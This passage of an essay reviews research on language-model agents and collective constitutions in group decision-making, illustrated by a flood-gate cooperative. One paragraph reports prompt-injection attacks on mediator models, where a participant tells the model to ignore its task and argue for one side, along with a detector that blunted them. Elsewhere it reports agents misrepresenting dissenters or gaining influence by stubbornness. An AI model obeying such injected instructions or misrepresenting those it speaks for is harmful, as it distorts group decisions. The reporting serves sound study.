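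The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, on the records of 1,828 participants and tested them on 462 others. Each model received the question, a participant's opinion and the draft, and had to write that participant's critique. One participant accepted some kind of wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. Before fine-tuning, the larger model wrote a critique questioning whether there should be a tax at all. After fine-tuning, it wrote one that agreed with the draft and warned against a tax so severe that people would leave.

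The mediator then revised its drafts using the agents' critiques instead of the participants' own. Another model estimated how strongly each participant would agree with the result. Using fine-tuned agents changed this estimate little or not at all, even when they replaced everyone in the group. Models without fine-tuning did clearly worse.

However, when an agent replaced only one participant, even a poor critique barely changed a language-model judge's rating of the final statement. The researchers attributed this to the mediator, which tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest. An agent could therefore misrepresent a lone dissenter badly and still pass the test.

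The experiment also made the agents' task much easier, because each person had already written an opinion on the question and the agent only had to react to a draft. No participant judged the agents' work. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* recommends using such agents in simulations, for example to test a decision procedure before people use it, but not as substitutes for human accountability.

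### Agents that speak from memory

The agents in *Habermolt* write the opinions too. They work on a public website, which had 159 agents and 140 deliberations by May 2026. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes, called its memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those it thinks its notes cover well enough, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. It can do this without the user knowing that the deliberation exists. If the user sends it to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them about the topic.

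Each agent can read all the opinions, propose a statement for the whole group and rank the proposed statements. The Schulze method, a voting rule, then compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of such victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its weakest victory. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until that agent next checks in. The group therefore always has an up-to-date result without anyone having to attend a meeting.

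The agents never talk to one another directly, and the paper lists direct conversation between agents as a largely unexplored option. So the platform is closer to virtual democracy than its name suggests. The important difference is that its agents can add options to the ballot.

This approach depends heavily on whether an agent's notes are enough to convey its user's view of a new topic. The researchers had no direct measure of this, so they measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, using cosine similarity. This measure compares numerical representations of two texts and approaches 1 as their meanings converge. The 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745. The 33 opinions that followed an interview about the topic were more varied, with an average of 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began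 with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

This is probably because the model falls back on its own default view when the notes do not settle the matter. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, did no better, scoring 0.747. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions either. The comparison is not conclusive, because 33 opinions is a small sample and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. But when a questionnaire mentions floods only once, a hundred agents could fall back on the same default view and produce what looks like a consensus of the cooperative's members.

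The platform relies on users to catch such mistakes. They can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows them a recent action that may have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own service, only 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting the notes changes the agent's later opinions but not its earlier ones, so users with more active agents have more to correct by hand. The platform also does not record whether a user revised an opinion because the agent made a mistake or because the user had a change of mind.

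### Agreement that decides nothing

A statement that every agent can accept may be too vague to act on. *Habermolt* compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' users, relative to a baseline, and rated how actionable it was from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

The platform's method produced the most representative statements but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for actionability. The most actionable statements, at 3.9 and 2.9, came from a single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific. The researchers conclude that a designer has to trade representativeness against actionability, but their two judges disagreed widely about how much representativeness is lost. One judge found that the specific statement beat the baseline for 26 per cent of agents,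 compared with 62 per cent for the platform's statement. The other judge's figures were 87 and 93 per cent, which would be a small loss for a much more useful answer.

Agents also agreed too easily in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Each agent interviews the person it represents and then joins a group discussion, where it sends one message per round. A separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

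In 1,000 trial runs, the agents, representing imaginary people, discussed how to govern swarms of AI agents. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest round the rules allowed. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others. The cooperative faces a similar trade-off. Even if a hundred agents endorsed "protect the town and spare the oyster beds where possible", the engineer would still not know where to set the gate.

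### What gives an agent influence

The budget also made it possible to measure which agents got their way. Anthis and colleagues compared the budget each person wanted with the one the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the percentage the person wanted for priority i, and gᵢ is the percentage it received. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80. A higher figure means the group's budget was closer to what the person wanted.

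In 5,947 simulated deliberations, again with imaginary people, the researchers randomly varied six things about each agent. Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state the budget figures their person preferred. Exaggerating those figures worked better than giving none, but worse than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Among the five models tested, agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those built on Mistral Large had the least. Whether an agent relied on structured logic or on personal stories made no significant difference.

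Habermas hoped that the better argument would win. This experiment found that an agent can gain an advantage from speaking at length, from stubbornness and from its place in the speaking order, though it did not measure the quality of arguments. In the cooperative, a fishing family that instructed its agent in two polite sentences could lose out to a farmer who ordered his or her agent not to give way. Running every agent on the same model and rotating the speaking order would remove some of these advantages. Limiting how much each agent may say might remove others, but Anthis and colleagues have not yet tested this. Stubbornness is harder to regulate because some members have good reason to refuse a compromise.

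A participant can also try to bypass the discussion by writing instructions to the model that drafts the group's statement, such as to ignore its task and argue for one side. Gudiño-Rosero found that standard models were widely vulnerable to these attacks, especially when opinion was closely divided. A detector combined with further training made the attacks much less effective.

### How people rate being represented

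Anthis and colleagues then recruited people in the United States to take part in three versions of the budget exercise, each on a different question of AI safety. The 746 people in the final analysis rated their satisfaction with each version.

| Version | What the participant did | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Joined a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, after which an agent spoke for them | 6.9 |
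| Single AI | Gave an interview, after which one model wrote the budget | 6.1 |

By these ratings, sending an agent closes a little over half of the gap between using the single AI and taking part in person. The paper's summary gives 68 per cent, which matches a longer satisfaction questionnaire. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between direct discussion and the agents.

Participants did not talk to each other in any of the versions, so "direct discussion" meant being the only human in a group of machines. When the researchers asked them to compare an AI representative with a discussion among people, opinion split evenly. That is the comparison that matters for the cooperative, but participants had to imagine the discussion among people.

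People also changed their minds. Participants moved an average of 15.4 per cent of their own budget between priorities during a direct discussion, and 13.9 per cent when an agent spoke for them. Some of this is probably the usual inconsistency of people answering the same question twice. Still, the small difference may encourage those who fear that people learn nothing from a debate they did not join. It doesn't help with the flood, though, because the cooperative's members will be asleep while their agents talk.

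Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. One complained that the agent had been "steamrolled", and people with less cooperative agents were more enthusiastic than average about being represented. Members may therefore want agents that take more than their share of influence. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating such a system. The study measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy, but did not test whether the agents secured the budgets that their users would have negotiated for themselves.

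### Party-level digital twins in Switzerland

Politicians leave a long public record, so an agent can represent them without an interview. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their votes, their speeches and other political documents from 2003 to 2023. For each lawmaker, a language model turned these records into a network linking documents, policies, votes and the people each policy affects. The agent consults this network and can trace its claims to their sources. Together, a party's agents form its "digital twin", which is meant to represent the whole party.

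The test covered 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between January 2024 and February 2026. For each proposal, every agent wrote a statement of its lawmaker's position. A mediator model combined these into four short candidate statements for the party. The agents rated and criticised the candidates, and the mediator revised the best one. This went on for five rounds.

Gudiño-Rosero then asked whether these statements reflected the range of views within a party better than its own press releases did. He grouped the lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted a faction as covered if its agents rated how well a statement represented them at 3.75 out of 5 or higher on average. A statement that covers two of four factions has 50 per cent coverage, whatever the size of the factions.

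The table gives the number of proposals on which the model's statements had clearly better coverage than the press release. The agents based their ratings on the legislative records. As a check, a model also rated the texts using the same lawmakers' speeches about the proposals. The last column shows how closely the two kinds of rating agreed about the press releases (1 is perfect agreement).

| Party | Ratings from records | Ratings from speeches | Correlation |
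|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not given |

The results for the Social Democrats and the Greens hold up well. The Liberals' advantage largely disappears when the ratings come from speeches, and the agents for the Centre and the Swiss People's Party poorly reflected what their lawmakers said. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may be more varied, or that conservative speakers less often state outright what they want done. He does not rule out bias in the models' training data.

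The comparison also favours the model because the mediator had five rounds of feedback from the agents that would later score its work, while the party's press officers had none. A press release may be meant to project unity, so a party might not want it to cover every faction. A statement that gives each faction something it recognises can also hide their disagreement, which voters may want to know about.

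The lawmakers' agents had an easier task than the cooperative's agents would. Each agent received its lawmaker's actual vote on the proposal and only had to explain it, since Gudiño-Rosero does not let the agents vote. He also warns that historical records may be a poor guide in a crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

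## Third view: agree on written values first and train the model on them

An AI representative speaks for someone who isn't there to correct it. If it misstates an oyster grower's view at 3 a.m., she learns about it from the transcript at breakfast, when the silt is already on her beds. Supporters of the third view want the members to argue beforehand and agree on a collective constitution, a written list of principles based on public input. Developers then train a model on the list, so that when a quick decision is needed, the model only has to apply it.

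Suppose the cooperative adopted a principle last spring that no group of members should bear the whole loss from a flood. If the gate stays shut, the farms and the town bear all of it, and if it opens fully, the fishing families do. Opening it halfway splits the loss between the lowest farms and the fishing families, so the principle favours that option. The owner of a low field may hate the decision, but she had months to read the principle and campaign against it, which she could not have done with a list of fitted weights.

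Ordinary preference training gives her even less to dispute. As Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, a small group of paid contractors compares the answers, following instructions from an even smaller group of company employees, and it is very hard to trace how any one comparison affected the model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, add the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that, because people will go on disagreeing about morality, developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair instead of trying to find the true moral theory and program it in. Gabriel argues that they should find these principles through a procedure that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. Someone who dislikes a principle may still accept it if the procedure was fair.

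### From a thousand Americans to 75 principles

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on principles that members of the public had written and voted on, and they believe it is the first such model. The team came from the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works to give the public more say over AI.

They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a trial run without this filter attracted a lot of spam. The sample therefore left out people who had never heard of chatbots, though chatbots may affect them too.

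The participants used the Polis platform to write short statements about how a chatbot should behave and to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. The participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything.

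Polis next sorts the voters into opinion groups, using only their votes. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which the rows differ most. This gives each voter a position on a two-dimensional map, which k-means clustering divides into groups of people who are close together. Polis found two groups among the Americans.

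For each statement s, the researchers calculated a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

Each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. Because the score is a product, one hostile group can sink a statement that most people like. In the cooperative, with three groups, it might work like this:

| Statement | Farms | Town homes | Fishing families | All households | GAC |
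|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate early in any flood | 95% | 90% | 10% | 85% | 0.09 |
| No group should bear the whole cost | 80% | 90% | 100% | 85% | 0.72 |

Both statements have the support of 85 households, but only the second has broad support in every group. The fishing families get this protection only if Polis places them in a group of their own. If they vote like the town on most other matters, Polis may group them with the town, and 70 per cent of the combined group would agree with opening early. The first statement's score would then rise from 0.09 to 0.67. Some critics also doubt that a consensus found by calculation is worth as much as one that people reach by talking.

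The Americans mostly agreed with each other. The median statement scored 0.70, which makes it about as contentious as one that 85 per cent of voters support and 10 per cent oppose. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could cross partisan lines. Perhaps it could, but people easily agree that a chatbot should be honest, and the voters never had to give up one value for another.

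### Editing the public's words

To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in the constitution that Anthropic was already using for its Claude models, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. Matching the number of ideas made the two lists easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. The resulting cut-off, a score of 0.723, has no significance of its own. With two groups, a statement passes if about 85 per cent of each group agree, but with three groups it needs about 90 per cent. The cooperative's principle about sharing the cost would have narrowly missed the cut-off.

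Three researchers then merged similar statements by hand and settled their differences by consensus. Anthropic's list used the word "harmless" six times, which gives the idea extra weight in training. Huang and colleagues chose not to repeat ideas in the public list, since several people may have submitted the same idea only because they had not seen each other's statements. They gave every principle equal weight, although some surely mattered more to people than others. They also turned each statement into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

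The finished constitution has 75 principles and shares roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. The public constitution puts more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often describes what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Some principles would give a model very little guidance, such as those favouring the response that is "most acceptable" or has "the least jealousy towards humans".

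Klingefjord and colleagues complain mainly about vagueness. They list six comments from the project, including "The AI should be fun", and question whether two people who vote for such a comment share any value. The list is somewhat unfair, because only one of the six made it into the published constitution. That comment was about remaining unbiased and stating only proven facts, and the editors merged it with another. But the objection applies just as well to the phrase "most acceptable".

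### Training a model to judge answers by the list

The training method, Constitutional AI, replaces some of the human raters in preference training with a language model. The developers give the model they are training a set of prompts that might draw out harmful answers, and it writes two answers to each. A language model then picks the answer that better fits a principle from the constitution. Training then proceeds through a reward model, as it does with human choices. In an earlier stage, the model criticises and rewrites its own drafts. Huang and colleagues still relied on people's choices for helpfulness.

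No one tells the model what to do when principles conflict. The public constitution favours both the response least likely to cause harm and the one most likely to "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter". Huang and colleagues included each principle separately and left such trade-offs to the model, though they accept that real use would need much more human input on them. Klingefjord and colleagues add that several principles may bear on the same answer, and that it is difficult to work out which of them produced it. The owner of the low field could read the whole list and still be wrong about which principle led the model to flood her land.

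### What changed in the model

The researchers also trained a baseline model on Anthropic's constitution. The two models had the same pretraining, prompts, human feedback, number of training steps and random seed, and differed only in the list of principles.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test that asks questions the model cannot answer from the information it has. A question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them struggles with his phone. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The public model was less biased than the baseline on all nine social dimensions, including age, religion and disability. Bias fell by a comparatively large amount on disability, which fits the public list's emphasis on accessibility. However, the researchers trained only one model per constitution, so some of the improvement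 could be due to chance variation in training.

The public model was about as capable as the baseline. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it answered 72.3 per cent of questions correctly and the baseline 72.4 per cent. On school mathematics problems they scored 85.6 and 85.2 per cent. People who chatted with both models found them equally helpful. Their harmlessness scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which means that one model would win about 53 of every 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues write that the baseline did better, but their table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would mean that the public model did.

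The models also handled contested topics differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists believe it was real, while the baseline declined to answer. When asked whether to legalise murder, the public model was more likely to argue against it, and the baseline was more likely to refuse to discuss it. Two of the researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences after reading both constitutions, so the examples don't show how common such differences are.

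On political opinion surveys, the public model's answers matched those of Americans less closely than the baseline's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which would not answer surveys the way they would. A model trained on a group's constitution can therefore give different answers from one trained to predict the same group's votes. The cooperative would have to specify which it wanted, because a model that has learned to stay neutral would not give an engineer the gate position they need.

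None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to measure this. Both models also trained on the same harmful prompts, which the researchers had not adapted to the public's principles. Whether a model applies a principle to cases unlike those in its training is a separate question. The experiment does show that public principles can replace a company's own in training with almost no loss of ability. It used models from 2023, but the procedure does not depend on their age.

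### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, wanted a record of what people value that would also show which value comes first in a given situation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion for making choices that is not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend wants a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because she cares about it for its own sake.

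A chatbot interviews each participant about how a language model should respond to a particular message, for example one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is meant to move past slogans such as "pro-choice" and find out what the participant would pay attention to when giving advice. Each interview produces a values card. One card was about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another was about helping her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. The two cards came from opposite sides of the abortion debate, but an adviser could easily act on both.

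Participants then compare pairs of cards and choose the wiser value for the situation. Each judgement adds a link to the moral graph. The link consists of the context, one card, and the card judged wiser in that context. In the cooperative, one card might be about saving this season's harvest and another about making sure every household can still earn its living next year. If members think the second is wiser when the river is rising and nobody's life is at risk, the graph records that priority for that context. They could rank the cards differently for a dry summer.

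A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the process on three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt that it represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Many said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. Values from people with direct experience often ranked highest, although the researchers had not told anyone whom to treat as an expert. In the abortion case, the highest-ranked values included some from women who had sought advice about having an abortion.

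That last result should interest the fishing families, who know more than anyone else about what silt does to an oyster bed. A vote on which value is wiser, unlike a vote on the gate itself, gives their neighbours a chance to recognise this expertise, though they may not take it. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their approach is not the best one for situations that are fundamentally about power, where one side wins and another loses, and the decision about the flood gate is close to being one of those.

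Participants gave high ratings to the process and the graph. They did not rate any decisions, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work. Their paper offers a better answer to conflicting principles than *Collective Constitutional AI* does, but less evidence that the answer works in practice.

### Communities that write their own constitutions

A thousand Americans voting on a chatbot for everyone are in a very different situation from a hundred households that share a river. *Community Models* describes how CIP later adapted its method for small groups. Members propose and vote on principles through Polis, and the software keeps those with high support in every opinion group.

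These models get no further training. When someone asks a question, the model compares it with the group's constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it before replying. The cooperative could therefore amend its constitution and have the new version in force within hours, but whoever runs the software could also amend it.

CIP describes three groups that completed the process. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with local examples. Nigerian social media influencers wanted warnings about ethical risks and advice that suggested local solutions before outside ones. The Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison sentences, wanted a safe place to ask questions, because therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear. Under the project's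 constitution, the model must always recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this.

Members had been enthusiastic about writing the constitutions, but hardly anyone then used the models. For everyday tasks, members could get what they wanted by giving an ordinary chatbot the right instructions. CIP also found that people tend to offer abstract values before concrete needs. People can easily agree on "be fair", but find it much harder to say what a fair answer looks like or where existing models go wrong. CIP now suggests starting from specific failures. Its public list, the *Community Model Library*, has 22 entries, but some are plainly experiments, such as those based on quotations from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch.

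CIP concluded that collective constitutions are most useful where a system makes decisions for a whole group and no individual can opt out by writing a better prompt. Its examples are school tutoring, hospital triage and court caseloads. Controlling a flood gate is a similar case. So far, though, the evidence comes from personal chatbots, where collective constitutions were least useful.

### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

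OpenAI's chatbots have far more users than any community model. The company sets out how its chatbots should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In August 2025 it published *Collective alignment*, the results of a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English, though they could write in their own language.

Participants, who did not read the Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience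 and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how much the Spec contributed to the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model may have agreed with people partly because it had already learned from data about human preferences. An instruction such as "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can also support several different rankings.

OpenAI looked for possible amendments in two ways. A reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognize an indirect hint of suicide, which the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed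 the proposals internally and did not show the final wording to the participants.

One amendment that passed allows political content for a broad audience on any subject, including a particular politician or party, unless it exploits the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). OpenAI turned down two other changes that had considerable support, as LLMBase reports in *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI feared individual targeting on a large scale. Many also wanted to allow erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research on safeguards.

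These reasons are respectable, because participants had judged one conversation at a time and nobody had asked them to consider what a million tailored political messages might do to an election. But OpenAI's own staff weighed the public's wishes against the risks, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect the Spec's highest-ranking rules. Members of the cooperative would call this a consultation if their board asked for comments and then wrote the flood rules itself.

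In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, which draws on the same participants and avoids some of the vagueness of general principles. For each prompt, participants had rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The cleaned data has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Some contradict each other. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context.

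Hitzig and colleagues kept the full collection of criteria and also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that better met the criteria in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50. The criteria put about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the group's combined ranking. So even criteria that people wrote for one specific question are a weak guide to what any one person will prefer, though a better guide to what the group prefers. The short version did as well as the full one, but it left out the Islamic context, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

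### What developers do with public input in late 2026

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. In its more recent *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it is investing in collective alignment. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI still writes the document and sets the boundaries, as Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers and users can direct the models only within those boundaries.

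In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with an 84-page constitution intended to give Claude good judgement and an ethical character, according to *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026). Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who helped write the constitution, discussed the work in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they want from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work (*2026 Public Benefit Report*). A company can learn a good deal about its customers from such a survey, but the customers don't get to vote on a principle.

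Other researchers collect public preferences without writing principles. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons of model answers by people in five countries. The researchers found that the answers people usually have to choose between are too alike to reveal how their values differ, so they prompted models to produce more varied ones. Anyone can train on the dataset, but it is too large for a member of the public to read and challenge, which is a problem written principles were supposed to solve.

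OpenAI and Anthropic now want their models to use more judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. That may well make the models better, but it weakens the case for the third view, because members settle less by voting on the text when decisions depend more on the model's judgement.

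## Fourth view: help the group decide, but do not decide for it

Suppose that on the night of the flood, the cooperative's model correctly predicts that 58 households would vote to open the gate halfway and 42 to open it fully. Supporters of the fourth view hold that the cooperative still hasn't decided anything. They would use language models to inform members, draft proposals and look for compromises, but leave the decision to people.

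People who hold this view distinguish between what people would do and what they have done. A neighbour may know for certain that a farmer would sell a field at a given price, but the neighbour doesn't own the field until the farmer sells it. Likewise, a perfect election forecast doesn't elect anyone. Voting, like selling or promising, changes what other people are entitled to do, and predicting a vote doesn't make that change.

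Even in an emergency, predicting the members' wishes accurately would not entitle a model to move the gate. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient has to guess what the patient would want, but her right to operate comes from the law and her hospital. A passer-by who could guess better would still have no right to operate. The members could vote to give the model the power to move the gate, and its accuracy might be a good reason to do so, but its authority would then come from their vote.

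Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, also doubt that there is a single fact for the model to predict, because they think a group's will does not exist independently of the procedure used to find it. A show of hands, a secret ballot and a day's discussion might each favour a different gate position, so even a perfect model can predict the result of only one of them, and someone has to choose which. They mention Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer interviews one citizen a year and then works out who should govern. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of public opinion to guide people, but warn against using them to make binding decisions.

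### What a vote does besides pick a winner

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) lists six values that democratic procedures serve. Lazar and Manuali consider three of them, equality, authorisation and participation, valuable in themselves. Officials will always have more influence than other people, but an equal vote affirms that everyone has the same standing. Authorisation is the control that lets citizens hold those who act for them to account. Participation matters because, on some philosophical views, taking part in politics is part of living well. If a model predicted a vote perfectly, an oyster grower would get the same gate position as she would from the vote, but she would have taken no part in the decision and had no control over anyone acting for her.

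The remaining values are benefits of democratic procedures. Conciliation means people with opposed interests can live together because the losers have a reason to accept defeat. Transformation means people change their views by dealing with one another. Collective intelligence means a group decides better by pooling what its members know.

Lazar and Manuali put the most weight on conciliation. A member who sees that she has lost a show of hands has a strong reason to accept the result, although they grant that the reason is weaker for someone who always loses. If a language model produces the result, she can't inspect how it turned the members' answers into a gate position. Running it again with a different random seed might give another answer. When much is at stake, someone also has an incentive to manipulate the model with hidden instructions. Lazar and Manuali conclude that procedures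 for settling conflicts of interest must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable". A majority vote with protection for minorities and basic rights meets this standard, and they suspect that language models never will.

This objection is strongest against a single model that reads everyone's views and writes a verdict. It is weaker against virtual democracy, because anyone can recount the predicted votes, and a developer can fix the random seed so that the same input always gives the same output. But suppose the model wrongly predicts that a fishing family would vote to open the gate fully. Rerunning the prediction would not show the family why the model made it, and a recount would repeat the mistake.

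Lazar and Manuali's doubts about collective intelligence involve Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to questions with a right answer. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters make their mistakes independently. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority has about a 98 per cent chance. If 101 agents with the same individual accuracy run on one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. Real agents would fall between these cases, depending on how much they reflect the differences between their members. Lazar and Manuali add that political argument brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and that participants sometimes propose something nobody had thought of.

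Supporters of this view value transformation for the meeting between opponents as well as for the better-considered views it produces. A simulated deliberation might correctly predict that a farmer would change his mind after hearing from an oyster grower. But if the simulation runs overnight, the farmer wakes up without having heard from her and understands her position no better than before.

Lazar and Manuali do see uses for language models in what they call the informal public sphere, where people talk, look for information and criticise those in power without making official decisions. Models could moderate discussions, reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism, translate for people who don't speak the national language well and explain government documents. They could also summarise public consultations, once researchers know how to check the summaries properly. Lazar and Manuali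 worry that models miss points that only a few people make, such as a warning from the minority that a policy would badly harm. They surveyed the research in mid-2024, so their complaints about performance may be out of date, but their argument about losers doesn't depend on how well models perform. They also accept that all six values matter much more when a state uses force than when a company decides how its chatbot should talk.

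### Citizens, factions and illusions of consensus

The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* examines how making decisions affects the people who make them. It contrasts two purposes of civic life, aggregating preferences and forming citizens. In ancient Athens, most male citizens spent a year on the council that ran the state, although a few professional administrators could have decided things much faster. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured America in the 1830s, thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but that serving on one taught people to take responsibility. The Cosmos Institute argues that no AI system can teach responsibility, because people learn it by answering for the consequences of their decisions alongside others who share them.

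The argument is about habits, so it is a weak objection to using a model on one night. It would be stronger if the model went on to settle the irrigation fees and the dredging, because members would then have few occasions left to practise governing themselves. The Athenian example is also less encouraging than it first appears, because only 10 to 12 per cent of the people under Athenian rule had political rights, and their Assembly put its own generals to death after the battle of Arginusae.

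*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) builds on a criticism by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, who think AI engineers misunderstand democracy when they try to remove conflict and the struggle for power from it. People usually enter politics as members of groups with lasting interests, and they can accept a defeat partly because they expect to bargain again. The fishing families might put up with silt this year if the farms paid for dredging next year. A model that only predicts votes on tonight's gate position can't offer them that bargain. Such bargaining can be slow, though. American doctors, patients and donors' families argued for at least a decade over a new rule for allocating kidneys before reaching a compromise most of them could accept.

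Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, studied what the developers of Polis mean by consensus. She argues that people usually reach consensus by talking, whereas Polis finds it in voting patterns. A Dutch civic association tried the platform once and gave it up, partly because of concerns about data protection. The association's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told her that Polis had identified a consensus among statements that had no real connection with one another. One association's experience is weak evidence, and Connor found no other public complaint of this kind.

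She also examined an experiment with Claude. In 2018, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss how to improve the area. The developers later had Claude summarise the residents' comments and write new statements likely to win agreement, such as "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents had agreed on much more pointed statements, voting 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it, and 481 to 17 that the town needed more competitive internet prices. Claude's statements left out these grievances, and most were calls for an unspecified "we" to do better. Connor warns of "illusions of consensus", in which a group believes it agrees but has agreed on nothing it could act on.

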